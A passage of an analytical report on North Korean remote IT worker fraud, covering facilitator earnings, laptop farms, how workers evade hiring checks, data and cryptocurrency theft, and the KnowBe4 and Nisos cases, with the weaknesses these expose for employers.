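| Facilitators | Money the scheme brought in | What the facilitators received | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One man in Nashville | More than $250,000 | $15,100 | About 6% |
| One man in New York | More than $943,000 | $89,000 | About 9% |
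| Six people in the New Jersey network | More than $5 million | Nearly $700,000 | About 14% |
| One woman in Arizona | About $17 million | $176,850 | About 1% |

The shares are rough because the table leaves out the income of the New York man's alleged partners and most of the totals are minimums. Even so, laptop hosts appear to earn little, considering that they are the people police can most easily find.

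If a facilitator receives $10,000 and keeps 6 percent, as in Nashville, $9,400 is left to send abroad. The FBI estimates that the North Korean government receives 85 to 90 percent of the revenue. If that share applies to the $9,400, the government gets about $8,000 to $8,500 and the worker about $900 to $1,400, before any costs of moving the money. The worker's share is close to the MSMT's estimate that a worker may keep as little as 5 to 10 percent.

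The FBI's figure of 85 percent for the state's share of a salary can't be right for every job. Where an American was the visible employee, Nisos thought the facilitator probably took half, which would leave too little for the state to take 85 percent. The FBI's figure may describe only the money that reaches the North Korean team.

Individual jobs also bring in much less than a developer's usual annual salary. The October indictment covers about $3 million from roughly 70 employers, or about $43,000 each, and the New Jersey network averaged around $50,000. Many of these jobs probably lasted well under a year, and the teams needed a steady supply of new ones.

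### How the workers recruit facilitators

According to the FBI, the workers recruit facilitators on well-known job boards, often by advertising freelance work with simple tasks such as attending an interview for someone else or keeping a laptop at home. They claim to be Chinese or other East Asian developers who need a temporary presence in the United States, or Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. They invent companies and produce official-looking documents to support these stories. Some teams have discussed where to find Americans in financial difficulty online, and they prefer people who will do what they are paid for without asking questions.

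A facilitator may know only part of the truth. Someone who hosts a laptop for a supposed Ukrainian refugee might believe the whole story. Someone who does a job interview under another person's name must know he is deceiving the employer, but may not know that North Korea benefits.

A defence contractor's employee in Virginia, who pleaded guilty in October 2026, is the hardest case to classify. *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he lent his identity and top secret security clearance, hosted laptops and used a third person's identity without consent. He accepts that the scheme probably benefited North Korea but says he didn't know this at the time. A researcher at the security firm DTEX had already identified him as a facilitator, but until recently wasn't sure whether he was actually a victim of impersonation.

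Other facilitators knew much more. The New York man ran a company that supplied "certified" IT workers to American clients, and he knew the workers were abroad and using false or stolen identities. The Justice Department's *Maryland Man Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud* describes an American who conspired with someone in Shenyang to get himself hired as a developer by lying about his education and experience. The manager of the New Jersey network travelled to China twice in 2023 to discuss the scheme, and met people including a former classmate he knew was North Korean. He supervised at least five other facilitators, who together hosted hundreds of computers. According to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian Pleads Guilty in DC in Laptop Farm Scheme*, a Ukrainian broker sold stolen American identities that workers used to get jobs at 40 companies.

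These cases probably make facilitators look better informed than most of them are, because prosecutors choose people whose knowledge they can prove. But facilitators who are caught have a strong reason to claim ignorance. No one knows how many of the people now hosting laptops for strangers understand what the laptops are for.

### What changed by October 2026

The FBI's notice says the workers now pay Americans for a wider range of services because companies have become better at detecting them and the police have closed laptop farms. Most of these services undermine an assumption that employers make about remote staff.

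The person on a video call may not be the one who will do the job, though employers commonly assume he is. In July 2025 the FBI suggested asking a candidate to wave a hand in front of his face, which can disrupt AI-generated video, or to point the camera out of the window. An American paid to appear on camera passes both tests because his face and the view are real. If he uses his own name, his documents are also genuine.

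The same FBI advice recommended in-person drug tests or fingerprinting, assuming that nobody could do these from abroad. Fifteen months later, the FBI reported that workers were paying Americans to give urine samples and fingerprints for them. The practice isn't new, though it may have become more common. SecurityWeek reports that three Americans who lent workers their identities between 2019 and 2022 also helped them pass screening that included drug tests.

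Workers also rent facilitators' own social media and professional networking accounts, which can contain years of genuine posts and contacts that a newly built persona lacks.

More of the work now goes to people who are not North Korean. A North Korean team wins a job at a Western company, then hires a freelancer, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or a neighbouring country, to do some or all of it for a fraction of the salary. This gives another stranger access to the company's systems. Other freelancers in South Asia and West Africa apply by hand to as many openings as they can, or attend the interviews. Companies therefore can't rely on habits, language or working hours to recognise a North Korean worker, because the person doing the work may have no connection with the country beyond his pay, and may not know who his real employer is.

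Subcontracting could also help explain how the small number of workers reported by the MSMT might earn the revenue it estimated. A worker who passes work to freelancers can hold more jobs than he could do himself, and the FBI says facilitators help teams maintain more jobs at the same time. Nobody has published figures on how much work is subcontracted, so this remains a possibility.

The FBI also says that the workers ask active-duty soldiers to host laptops, and that they look for identities they could use to apply for jobs requiring a US security clearance. One of the three Americans who helped with the drug tests was a serving soldier and made more than $51,000. Fox News' *North Korea's fake IT worker scheme takes dangerous turn* (2026) adds that the workers target defence contractors whose staff hold clearances. An employer may trust a worker because of a clearance, but a clearance shows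 only that the government has investigated the person named on it, not that this person is operating the laptop.

The Virginia case gives some idea of how much such an identity helps in getting hired. His partners made at least 88 applications in his name between June and October 2025 and received nine offers, about one for every ten applications. The cell that Nisos infiltrated got one for every 2,200. The comparison is loose, because people with clearances are scarce and the cell applied indiscriminately. The longest of the Virginia jobs lasted only about three weeks and paid $4,800.

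Finally, an employer can still face threats after dismissing a worker who is thousands of miles away. Greig quotes the FBI as saying that workers have hired facilitators in the United States to intimidate people in person at victim companies and at the homes of laptop farm operators. Facilitators have also made in-person threats against companies that removed accounts connected with the workers. According to Otto, some former managers received threats after firing a worker. In other cases the workers demanded money and threatened to leak company data.

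Some of the intimidation is aimed at facilitators, to make them continue. A person who agreed to look after a laptop for a little extra money may find it hard to stop. The FBI advises anyone who is threatened to call the emergency services.

The FBI concludes that no single sign reliably identifies these workers, since much of what they do resembles ordinary remote work. It recommends "identity in depth", meaning several layers of checks that continue after hiring. It also warns that crude filters, such as lists of suspicious names, will exclude honest applicants, including people whose identities the workers have stolen.

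### Where the chain is fragile

A worker with a stolen identity has to get the laptop sent to someone other than the identity's owner. Asking to change the delivery address is therefore one of the few times he must draw attention to himself. Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists a mismatch between the claimed home, the identity documents and the shipping address as a warning sign. Honest employees also move house, so a mismatch is a reason to ask a few questions but not proof of fraud.

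The check fails when the worker applies under the facilitator's own name. In Virginia, the laptops went to the home of the 62-year-old man whose identity was on the applications, so there was no mismatch. One company still discovered the fraud, because the person on a video call to confirm his right to work didn't match that man's age or appearance. The company had hired the worker as a software engineer for a military project using generative AI, and it dismissed him after 32 hours of onboarding, before he had done any of the military work. A facilitator who appeared on the call himself would have avoided this, but he would have had to spend more time and take on more of the risk.

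Bank details can also expose the workers. IC3 tells online platforms to look for payment accounts in a different name from the user's and for frequent changes of account. Banks keep closing the workers' accounts, and each change that follows can alert the employer. A shell company hides the name of the person who is paid, but a client can look up the company and find that it has no employees.

Shared addresses are more revealing but harder to detect. If 20 companies each send one laptop to the same house, each company sees one employee at one address. Only an organization with information from several companies, such as a staffing agency, payroll provider, bank or security firm, can see the cluster. The same is true of a shared internet connection or a KVM device that turns up in several jobs. A single employer can find a cluster only if it has hired several of the workers, so the FBI advises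 companies to compare the bank details of all their staff. The move to smaller farms makes this less likely to work, because each address has fewer laptops to link.

With smaller farms, however, the North Koreans have to recruit and pay another person for each additional house, and any of these people may talk to the police or unplug the machines. CrowdStrike told Fox News that it finds one or two suspected IT worker cases every day, so the arrangements evidently fail often, though this doesn't show how many continue unnoticed. The company also assisted the October 2026 operation and expects it to have only a limited effect, mostly in the area where the raids took place.

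## What the workers do with their access

A North Korean IT worker who connects through a laptop in a facilitator's home has the same access as the employer's other developers. Most workers seem to use this access mainly to do their jobs. Many also copy source code or data, and some of them, once dismissed, threaten to publish it. A smaller number steal cryptocurrency. Theft of military technology seems to be the rarest, and most of the public evidence on it comes from one Californian company. This order is rough because employers notice some of these activities far more easily than others.

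### Ordinary work

The New Jersey network placed workers at more than 100 American companies, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) gives details of four of these companies in its indictment of one of the laptop hosts. At three of the four, prosecutors describe forged documents, unauthorised remote access and wages, but no theft of data or cryptocurrency. A Californian software firm paid one worker about $199,000 between January 2023 and May 2024. A semiconductor distributor in Massachusetts employed another for about ten months, and an online media company employed a third for five months. Few companies would pay a developer for more than a year without getting usable code, so the worker at the software firm probably did the job.

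The employers still lost money. The software firm spent about $282,000 on lawyers, repairs to its network and devices, and other expenses, more than it had paid the worker. Across the whole scheme, which brought in at least $5 million, such costs came to at least $3 million. A company that discovers a fake employee doesn't know at first what, if anything, he took, so it presumably has to investigate every system he could reach.

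### Copying code and data

Most workers record their screens for their superiors, and some also copy files. The FBI's public warning *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (23 January 2025) reported that workers had copied company code repositories, which hold a program's source code and its history, to their own online profiles and personal cloud accounts.

The FBI says that copying company code isn't uncommon among software developers. An honest developer needs a copy to work on, so the download looks normal. Where the copy goes is more revealing, and the FBI advises companies to watch for transfers to shared drives, cloud accounts and private repositories.

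The FBI also warns that workers could try to collect passwords and session cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in. These might let a worker use the company's systems from his own computer, without the laptop in the facilitator's house. The FBI gives no example of a worker attempting this.

### Extortion after dismissal

The same warning describes workers who were discovered by companies and then held stolen data and code for ransom. In some cases they published the code. The FBI said it had seen this "in recent months" but gave no number of cases.

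Human Resources Director's *North Korean scammers are getting hired, then holding companies to ransom* (2026) describes a later example from a cyber threat report by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre. A large New Zealand business had hired a remote contractor who used forged documents and a local address, while a New Zealand citizen received and operated his laptop. After he was exposed, the contractor threatened to release commercially sensitive information. The company ended the contract and refused to pay.

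Threats tend to come at the end of a worker's employment because a ransom demand any earlier would cost him a steady salary. After dismissal, he has nothing more to lose at that company. This doesn't explain every case, since the worker the security-training company KnowBe4 hired in 2024 began loading malware as soon as his laptop arrived.

Coder Trove, a firm quoted in the New Zealand article, thinks companies often dismiss these workers like any other employee and leave their access on. Cutting off access before the dismissal would prevent last-minute copying, but the worker would still have any files he copied months earlier.

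### Theft of cryptocurrency

Two related thefts in 2022 show how a hired worker can get close to an employer's money. In *United States of America v. Kim Kwang Jin* (2025), the U.S. Department of Justice accuses four North Koreans of stealing more than $900,000 in cryptocurrency from two companies and laundering it. The four had travelled to the United Arab Emirates, where they lived and worked as a team. They were still at large when the charges became public, so no court has tested the allegations.

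Kim Kwang Jin started work for a blockchain company in Atlanta around December 2020. He gave the company a Portuguese identity card with a real person's details and his own photograph. Jong Pong Ju joined a Serbian company that develops digital tokens in May 2021, under the name Bryan Cho. Five months later he recommended a developer called Peter Xiao, another member of the team, and the founder hired him too.

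In January 2022 the Serbian company's owner asked Jong for a video to verify his identity before giving him more access to its cryptocurrency. Jong filmed himself holding a forged Malaysian driving licence and stating his false name and the date. Seventeen days later he took tokens worth about $175,000.

In late March, Kim changed the code of two of the Atlanta company's smart contracts, programs that hold cryptocurrency and release it under fixed rules. He altered the withdrawal rules for two pools of money and took about $740,000.

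Both men denied the thefts. Jong told his employer that he had accidentally put a private key, the secret code that controls a cryptocurrency account, in a file on GitHub, which would have let a stranger find it and take the money. Kim blamed odd transactions that had started after he reorganised his code, and when the founder accused him he wrote, "I didn't do it!!! It's not me!!!" The team then sent the money through Tornado Cash, a service that mixes different users' cryptocurrency to hide its origin. Some of it ended up in exchange accounts that the other two men had opened with forged Malaysian identity cards.

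Prosecutors say the men did their early projects well to win trust and get access to the money. One of the exchange accounts dates from January 2021, about a month after Kim started and fourteen months before his theft, which fits a long-term plan. But the team could also have wanted the account for wages, and Kim may have decided to steal only after he got access to the contracts.

IT workers account for a small share of the cryptocurrency that North Korea steals. The MSMT lists 31 thefts by North Koreans in 2024, worth $1.19 billion, and attributes nine of them to IT workers. Those nine averaged about $2.5 million, while the other 22 averaged about $53 million.

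The attributions aren't consistent, however. Elsewhere in the same report, the MSMT cites a private company that also blames IT workers for thefts from Exclusible Penthouse and the exchange BTCTurk. The list assigns the first of these to an unidentified North Korean group and the second to hackers known as TraderTraitor. It also leaves out the online game Munchables, where the thieves gave the money back. The workers' share depends heavily on these three cases:

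| Thefts in 2024 attributed to IT workers | Number | Value | Share of all North Korean cryptocurrency theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those on the MSMT's list | 9 | $22.7 million | 2% |
| Also Exclusible Penthouse and BTCTurk | 11 | $78.6 million | 7% |
| Also Munchables | 12 | $141.1 million | 11% |

Even by the highest count, other North Korean thieves took nearly nine-tenths of the money. The MSMT doesn't explain how the workers got in for most of the listed thefts, so some workers may have robbed companies that never employed them.

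The Munchables thieves were much less prepared than the team in the Emirates. They took about 17,400 units of the cryptocurrency ether, but the outside services that could move it to another blockchain accepted at most three units at a time, so moving it all that way would have taken about 5,800 transfers. The official route had no such limit but imposed a 14-day wait. The thieves cashed out about $6,000, and the next day, after talking to the creator of the blockchain, they returned the stolen funds.

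### Restricted files at a defence contractor

The remaining employer in the New Jersey indictment is a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment and technologies. Prosecutors don't name it. The contractor hired three of the network's workers as software engineers within about six weeks, all under stolen identities:

| Stolen identity | Applied | Hired | Claimed home | Laptop sent to | Wages |
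|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan Duc N., known as "Jason" | 7 December 2023 | 9 January 2024 | California | New Jersey | $33,757 |
| William D. | 7 December 2023 | 25 January 2024 | Georgia | New York | $26,278 |
| Christopher M. | 21 January 2024 | 21 February 2024 | Georgia | California | $17,038 |

Someone using the same "Jason" identity had worked for the semiconductor distributor until two weeks before the application. None of the laptops went to the state where its user claimed to live. Christopher had a forged California driving licence but had told the company he lived in Georgia. The contractor either missed these mismatches or accepted an explanation for them.

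On 19 January 2024, a facilitator in New Jersey logged in to Jason's laptop and installed two remote desktop programs without permission. Between then and 2 April, someone abroad used the laptop to download files from the contractor's servers. The files included technical data that the United States controls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which restrict the transfer of military technology to foreigners. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Kejia Wang* (2025), the charging document against the network's manager, says the controlled information was "clearly marked as such".

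The facilitators were more careful with Christopher's laptop. At first the manager told the host in California not to install remote-access software, and in March he had the host connect a KVM device. The host installed the software on 30 March. The contractor dismissed Christopher on 3 April, and the wages of all three workers stopped at about the same time. The new software may have set off an alert, but this is only a guess from the dates, since prosecutors don't explain how the company found out. It had paid the three workers about $77,000 and lost about $106,000 more on lawyers, repairs and other costs.

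The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated, Nationwide Actions to Combat North Korean Remote Information*, from June 2025, gives the same dates for the theft and describes the ITAR markings. The Justice Department repeated the account in April 2026, after the manager and the New Jersey host pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. The person who downloaded the files has not faced trial, and prosecutors refer to him only as an overseas co-conspirator.

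According to the indictment, many of the stolen files related to controlled military technology. Prosecutors have not disclosed what the technology was, whether the worker needed any of the files for his assigned tasks, or who received them. The case shows that a fake employee took military data from an AI contractor, but not whether anyone in North Korea had asked for it.

### Why nobody knows how often workers steal

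Public cases don't reliably show how often these workers steal, because they leave out workers who were never noticed. Some of those workers may have done their jobs, taken nothing and left for better contracts, so theft would look more common than it is. Others may have copied a code repository and left quietly, which would have the opposite effect, and no one knows which group is larger.

Cryptocurrency theft is also much easier to detect than source code theft, so it is probably overrepresented in the public record. Stolen cryptocurrency disappears from the victim's account, and the transfer usually stays on a public ledger where investigators can follow it for years. Copying source code leaves the original in place, so an employer that kept poor records of downloads may never find out what was taken.

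Employers that do find a theft have good reasons to keep quiet. Two South Korean researchers writing for CSIS list damage to the company's reputation, loss of customers, legal exposure and liability under contracts. A company that has paid a ransom has even more to hide. A government agency made the New Zealand case public without naming the business.

Court cases aren't a reliable guide to how often these jobs end in data theft, because prosecutors choose which victims to describe. The New Jersey indictment includes one data theft among four employers. The overall rate could be much lower than a quarter, since prosecutors had every reason to include the most serious case, but we can't assume it is as low as one in a hundred, because they give little detail about what happened at the other companies.

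The MSMT's figures give a rough lower limit for the rate of cryptocurrency theft. It lists nine thefts for 2024 and estimates that there are 1,450 to 3,200 workers, which comes to one theft for every 160 to 360 workers. The true rate may be higher, because the MSMT lists only thefts it can attribute with confidence. Most workers probably have no access to cryptocurrency, so the rate among those who do would be higher still. There is no comparable figure for data theft or extortion. A senior FBI official told reporters in June 2025 that the scheme "appears to be more pervasive than ever", according to HR Dive, but more placements don't necessarily mean a higher rate of theft.

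### Wage earners, or access for the intelligence services

One view is that the workers are there to earn wages and theft is a sideline. Their managers set targets in dollars, and in the court papers prosecutors describe no theft by several workers who held jobs for months. The $22.7 million on the MSMT's list is only 3 to 7 percent of the total revenue it estimates the workers brought in during 2024. Theft also usually ends the job, so a well-paid worker has a reason not to steal.

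38 North leans towards this view. It also criticizes the MSMT for not establishing whether earning money is the workers' main mission or whether they increasingly combine it with opportunistic crime.

The other view is that North Korean intelligence can use the workers' access whenever it wants. Michael Barnhart, an investigator at DTEX, says in CyberScoop's *US nationals sentenced for aiding North Korea's tech worker scheme* that workers can steal intellectual property, disrupt networks or extort companies when the state tells them to. He also says that every North Korean hacker has been an IT worker or could be one, though not every IT worker can hack.

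The MSMT gives several examples of contact between the two groups, besides the intelligence office that does both freelance work and hacking. Teams in the Ministry of State Security also do both. In 2023 the ministry took over IT workers in Laos from another state body to expand its own IT work.

A more specific link involves Sin Chong Min, a manager of IT workers in North Korea. In early 2024 he was developing a cryptocurrency game called DeTankWar, with a website meant to steal players' login details and money. At the same time, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Moonstone Sleet was promoting a malicious game of the same name through a fake company. This is good evidence of cooperation, but the scheme targeted players and did not depend on access to an employer.

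Some of the workers' parent organisations could also use stolen military data themselves. The MSMT found that Ryugyong, a company with IT workers in China, also buys materials there for North Korea's weapons programmes, including drone components. If a worker for such a company found useful drawings, his superiors would at least know who might want them.

The defence contractor case is the strongest evidence for this view. Prosecutors say the New Jersey network looked for jobs at contractors with security clearances, and three of its workers got into the same company. But a network that wanted only wages might have done much the same, because defence contractors need software developers and a team that had found one company with weak checks would send it more applicants. The marked files are harder to explain as ordinary work, though a worker who copied everything he could reach would have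 copied them too.

The CSIS researchers go further, describing the workers as strategically infiltrating defence contractors and critical infrastructure. They mention a North Korean worker whom China arrested for trying to steal military technology, but don't say who sent him or what he wanted. If the account is right, wages alone probably don't explain the attempt, since it risked angering China, which hosts most of the workforce.

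Barnhart's own position reconciles these views. He thinks that most of the scheme is about revenue, but that the state gives malicious tasks to certain workers with privileged access. This fits the public evidence best, though that evidence doesn't include a case in which investigators can show that an intelligence officer told a worker inside a Western company what to take. As 38 North points out, the MSMT doesn't establish whether the workers and hackers cooperate systematically or only occasionally.

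If the workers steal only for money, the danger is greatest at companies where a developer can reach cryptocurrency or data worth a ransom. If intelligence officers can direct the workers, the danger extends to companies with secrets that the state values more than a worker's salary, such as weapons designs or an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work.

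## The KnowBe4 hire and two later cases

KnowBe4, an American company that trains other companies' staff to recognise online deception, hired a North Korean IT worker in 2024. It cut off his laptop 25 minutes after the first security alert. KnowBe4 disclosed the case voluntarily, and nearly everything public about it comes from the company.

### How he got the job

KnowBe4 already knew about the scheme. *North Korean Fake Employees Are Everywhere!*, Grimes's white paper for the company, notes that KnowBe4 had published two articles on the subject in late 2023. But the company expected fake applicants to avoid cameras and to use invented identities, which its background check would catch. The applicant it hired used a real American's identity and was willing to appear on video.

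KnowBe4 advertised on its own website for a principal software engineer to join its internal AI team. The applicant called himself Kyle and claimed to be a US-born citizen of Asian ancestry who had studied in Hong Kong and worked for several large American companies.

Kyle had four video interviews with various employees. In a later post about hiring, *North Korean IT Worker Threat*, KnowBe4's founder wrote that Kyle spoke very good English and knew his CV well (Sjouwerman, 2024). Kyle also sent a copy of an identity card with a real person's details; only the photograph was false. Investigators at other firms told KnowBe4 that the forgery was better than the ones they had received.

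According to Grimes, a second altered picture, for the company's personnel system, showed the interviewee's own face, which AI had placed over a stock picture of a stranger in glasses and office clothes. Sjouwerman says the company has no reason to think the applicant used AI in the interviews. Comparing his face with the picture therefore couldn't expose him. KnowBe4 published the picture as an AI fake based on a stock photograph, which caused some confusion because it was easy to assume that the man in the interviews was fake too.

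The background check came back clear because it described the real American. The references were very positive, but KnowBe4 had contacted the referees only by email. After accepting the job, Kyle gave a plausible excuse for having his laptop sent to an address that wasn't on his CV. KnowBe4 sent a Mac and a security key for logging in to that address, where anyone at the house could sign for the parcel.

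### Twenty-five minutes

The times below are in US Eastern time and come from *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024) and the white paper.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 July 2024, 9:55 pm | Someone switches on the laptop and tries to install malware. The security software alerts KnowBe4's security team. |
| A few minutes later | The team messages the new employee on Slack, the company's chat system, and offers help. |
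| Before 10:20 pm | He blames his router. The team asks for a call, but he says he is unavailable and then stops replying. |
| About 10:20 pm | The team isolates the laptop from the company's network. |
| 23 July | KnowBe4 publishes its first account. |

The malware was an infostealer, a program that copies passwords and other data saved in web browsers. The person using the laptop tried to load it from a USB device and, when that failed, from a server on the local network. He also tampered with the session history, a record of activity on the machine.

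The employee who contacted the new hire on Slack thought he was helping a colleague. The new hire said he had been following a guide to fix a slow router and might have compromised the laptop by accident. His explanation didn't match the alerts. When he avoided a voice call and then stopped replying, the security team began to suspect him as well as the software.

The fake worker couldn't have reached much. During training, which lasted at least a week, new KnowBe4 employees had only email, Slack, Zoom and a training system with no real customer data. In its reader Q&A, KnowBe4 (2024) says he had no access to its code, private networks, cloud systems or customer data. His laptop was new and held only security and management tools. The company found in its review that the security software had blocked the malware before it ran and that he had opened only his own inbox, though he must also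 have used Slack to reply to the security team.

KnowBe4 dismissed him for breaking company policy and asked for the laptop back. To the company's surprise, the laptop arrived, and KnowBe4 gave it to the FBI. The delivery address led KnowBe4 to a laptop farm and the American helping to run it, and the company gave the FBI those details too.

### What the company saw and what it inferred

KnowBe4 saw the alerts, the Slack messages and the change of address directly, but it inferred that the employee was North Korean. It shared its data with Mandiant and the FBI, and Grimes says the case had all the signs of the scheme. The false identity, laptop farm and KVM device make that conclusion very likely, but they don't identify the man.

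They don't show who was at the keyboard either. KnowBe4 treats the interviewee and the person using the laptop as the same man, but a KVM device passes on keystrokes without identifying who typed them. The interviewee could have been a proxy, and the facilitator in the house could have tried to install the malware.

KnowBe4 admits it can only guess at the hire's motive. It suggests that he hoped to find passwords left by a previous user. If so, he risked a good salary to search an empty laptop, which was unusual among the cases Grimes reviewed.

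The company's accounts also differ on how the worker used a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Sjouwerman first wrote that the worker used it to download the malware, while Grimes describes it as the KVM device that controlled the laptop. It may have done both.

KnowBe4 sells training against this kind of deception, so it had something to gain from the publicity. Sjouwerman (2024) reports in *How The Whole World Now Knows About Fake North Korean IT Workers* that the first post drew more than 125,000 views within days. He called it a public service announcement and admitted that the company had "egg on our face". When KnowBe4 later announced a free training module on safer hiring, it said it had "successfully prevented such an attempt". That overstates its success, since it hired the man and sent him a laptop, although it did prevent the harm that might have followed.

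The embarrassing parts of KnowBe4's account are easy to believe, because a security company gains little by inventing four interviews that failed to expose a fake applicant. The company has more to gain from saying that he reached nothing important, and that claim rests mainly on its own review. The claim is still plausible, given how little access KnowBe4 says it gives new staff.

### Which checks failed

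| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Four video interviews | Failed: the applicant appeared on camera and knew his CV |
| Background check | Failed: the records belonged to the real American |
| References by email | Failed: the replies were positive |
| Copy of an identity card | Failed: KnowBe4 didn't spot the false photograph |
| Delivery address | Failed: KnowBe4 accepted the excuse |
| Security software on the laptop | Worked: it blocked the malware and raised the alarm |
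| Follow-up by the security team | Worked: his answers made the team suspicious |
| Limited access for new staff | Worked: he had little to steal |
| Phone calls to referees | Not tried |
| Specialist test for forged documents | Not tried |
| Identity check when handing over the laptop | Not tried |
| Meeting in person | Not tried |

All the checks meant to establish his identity failed, and the ones that worked would have worked the same way on an honest employee who had downloaded something dangerous. KnowBe4's first post also admits that the names in the background check were inconsistent, a warning the company missed.

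### What KnowBe4 changed

By October 2024 KnowBe4 had made ten changes to its hiring. Recruiters must speak to referees by phone, and they can look up whether a number belongs to a mobile phone or an internet calling service. They search for the applicant's public profiles and, if something seems wrong, check the addresses on the CV against property and court records. Applicants must turn off blurred backgrounds on video calls. Recruiters who have doubts can ask someone who claims to live in Seattle where he likes to eat, and they report them to the head of security. The company was also moving to a new identity verification provider that looks for forged documents and compares faces.

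Sjouwerman says recruiters quickly found other suspicious applicants already in the system by checking two of the signs, internet phone numbers and the way applicants form their email addresses.

He says one change would have been enough to stop Kyle. KnowBe4 now sends a laptop only to an address on the application or to a nearby parcel shop that checks the recipient's identity. This would certainly have made things harder for Kyle, but address and ID checks can both fail. Grimes expects workers to start putting the laptop farm's address on the application, and says that the people who receive the laptops often carry fake identity cards showing their own photograph and the worker's assumed name. Sjouwerman himself says that people have found ways around having to collect equipment in person.

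KnowBe4 still doesn't require interviews in person. Sjouwerman says they wouldn't scale, and not all of its staff work in an office.

Within a few weeks of the first post, more than a dozen other companies told KnowBe4 that they had hired North Koreans or received large numbers of applications from them. Many asked KnowBe4 not to name them. Grimes thinks thousands of organisations have probably hired such workers, though he gives no calculation.

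### If he had installed nothing

KnowBe4 found its fake employee because he tried to install malware. According to Grimes, the company learned of the KVM device only after the malware alert, when it examined the data from the laptop.

If Kyle had started his training course that evening, KnowBe4 would have had no malware alert to investigate. After a week or more, he would have joined the AI team and received the access he needed for his work. Someone might have noticed him later, perhaps because he avoided the camera. But the 25 minutes show only how fast KnowBe4 reacted to malware, not how long it would have taken to discover a fake employee who behaved well.

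Deeba's *North Korean Hacker Lands Remote IT Job, Caught After VPN Slip* describes a worker whose employer caught him through his internet connection rather than through malware. A more careful worker could avoid either mistake.

### The worker Nisos watched

Nisos, the investigations firm that counted the 76 job offers, learned about the cell through a man who applied for a job at the firm in June 2025. Nisos suspected him almost at once, pretended to hire him and watched what he did. It published its account in 2026.

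Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026) describes a man who applied to be the firm's lead AI architect, working remotely from Florida. His CV copied phrases from the job advertisement, and he used an internet phone number and a new email address. Investigators found three more CVs online under the same name. Together they listed two universities and many different employers. Nisos' *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms* adds that he claimed to have used some tools before they existed.

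On 24 June an interviewer asked the applicant how a fictitious hurricane called George had affected his area in the past week. The applicant looked at another screen and said "How can I say?" Nisos thinks he was waiting for a chatbot to supply the answer. He then described minor rain and wind according to one Nisos post, and damage and disruption according to another. A nervous but honest applicant might also have played along, though one who really lived in Florida would probably have asked which hurricane the interviewer meant.

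When the interviewers asked the applicant to show earlier work on screen, he reported a connection problem and left the call. Nisos' *Hiring an Insider Threat…On Purpose* reports that the firm then made him a false job offer and sent him a laptop set up for monitoring. The laptop's camera showed a closet full of devices in Florida, and Nisos identified about 20 of the 40 or so devices on the network as part of the laptop farm. KVM devices connected the operatives to laptops from several employers.

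Nisos worked with law enforcement and, by its own account, used the worker as an unwitting source for several months. KnowBe4 isolated its worker's laptop after 25 minutes and still learned where the laptop had gone. Nisos could also see who else was employing the group, and it warned several American companies that it recognised. These companies hadn't known they were employing fake staff, so they are better evidence than KnowBe4 of what happens when a worker causes no alarm.

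The longer investigation also found that an administrator and a manager supervised the cell's team leads, who directed the operatives. The group talked on Discord, a chat service, and tracked its performance on a web dashboard. It recruited American facilitators through Reddit, Discord and adult webcam sites. Technology companies made up 42.6 percent of the employers it succeeded with, which ranged from small app developers to some of the largest American corporations.

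When Nisos cancelled the job and asked for its laptop back, the worker gave an address that matched neither his CV nor the place where the laptop had been sent. Nisos concluded that the laptop farm was moving. Investigators who had only the original address might soon have found no laptops there.

Nisos has high confidence that North Korea sponsored the cell, and moderate confidence that some operatives worked in Taraksan, North Korea. The second judgement rests largely on messages in which at least three operatives mentioned "Tarak". Nisos sells investigations of this kind, so it too benefits from the attention. Nisos says NBC News reviewed its footage and findings and interviewed its staff, which would give the story some outside scrutiny.

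Because the job was pretend, Nisos could learn how the cell found jobs and earned wages, but not what this man would have done with a real employer's secrets. It found that the cell concentrated on earning salaries rather than hacking. Watching also gave the cell time to apply for more jobs. The count of the cell's applications runs to September 2025, about three months after the interview.

Few employers could safely copy the method. US sanctions are one obstacle, and most companies have no investigators and no harmless laptop to offer.

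### The federal agency

On 28 July 2026, Todd Hemmen, a senior FBI cyber official, told a conference in Washington that the week before, the bureau had found a North Korean IT worker working for the federal government. Federal News Network, which covers the US government, reported his remarks in August. The Korean article *북한인인 줄도 몰랐다* (설, 2026) quotes him as saying that the FBI was still establishing the facts and that the problem was far more common in the private sector.

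*US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, 2026) reports that the agency remains unidentified. The FBI declined to comment to the news site TechCrunch about the case, according to a Ukrainian summary, *ФБР стверджує, що північнокорейський віддалений ІТ-співробітник працював на урядове агентство США* (Сизов, 2026). Nobody has said publicly what the worker did there, how he got the job, or whether he took data or money.

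Despite the headlines, it isn't clear that the agency hired him directly. Federal News Network thought he might have been a remote contractor, because direct federal employees go through extensive background investigations. That would make the case less surprising. The Maryland man who pleaded guilty to conspiring with someone in Shenyang had got work on a Federal Aviation Administration software project through a contractor. If the new case is similar, it is better evidence of how suppliers' staff are checked than of how civil servants are vetted.

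A Canadian case also involves an intermediary, a staffing firm brought in to recruit workers. Canadian HR Reporter's *Suspected North Korean operatives worked for B.C. government* (2026) quotes the firm's owner, who remembered one worker's CV, that of "Kevin", as "ideal for the situation".

Hemmen's reported remarks also leave out how the FBI found the federal worker. The agency may have noticed something and called the FBI, which would show that the agency's own checks had worked, or the FBI may have come across his name while investigating a laptop farm, which would not.

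## The US prosecutions from 2024 to 2026

American courts have so far punished facilitators rather than North Korean IT workers. Most of the facilitators lived in the United States, where the FBI could search their homes, while most of the workers are in China, Russia or North Korea.

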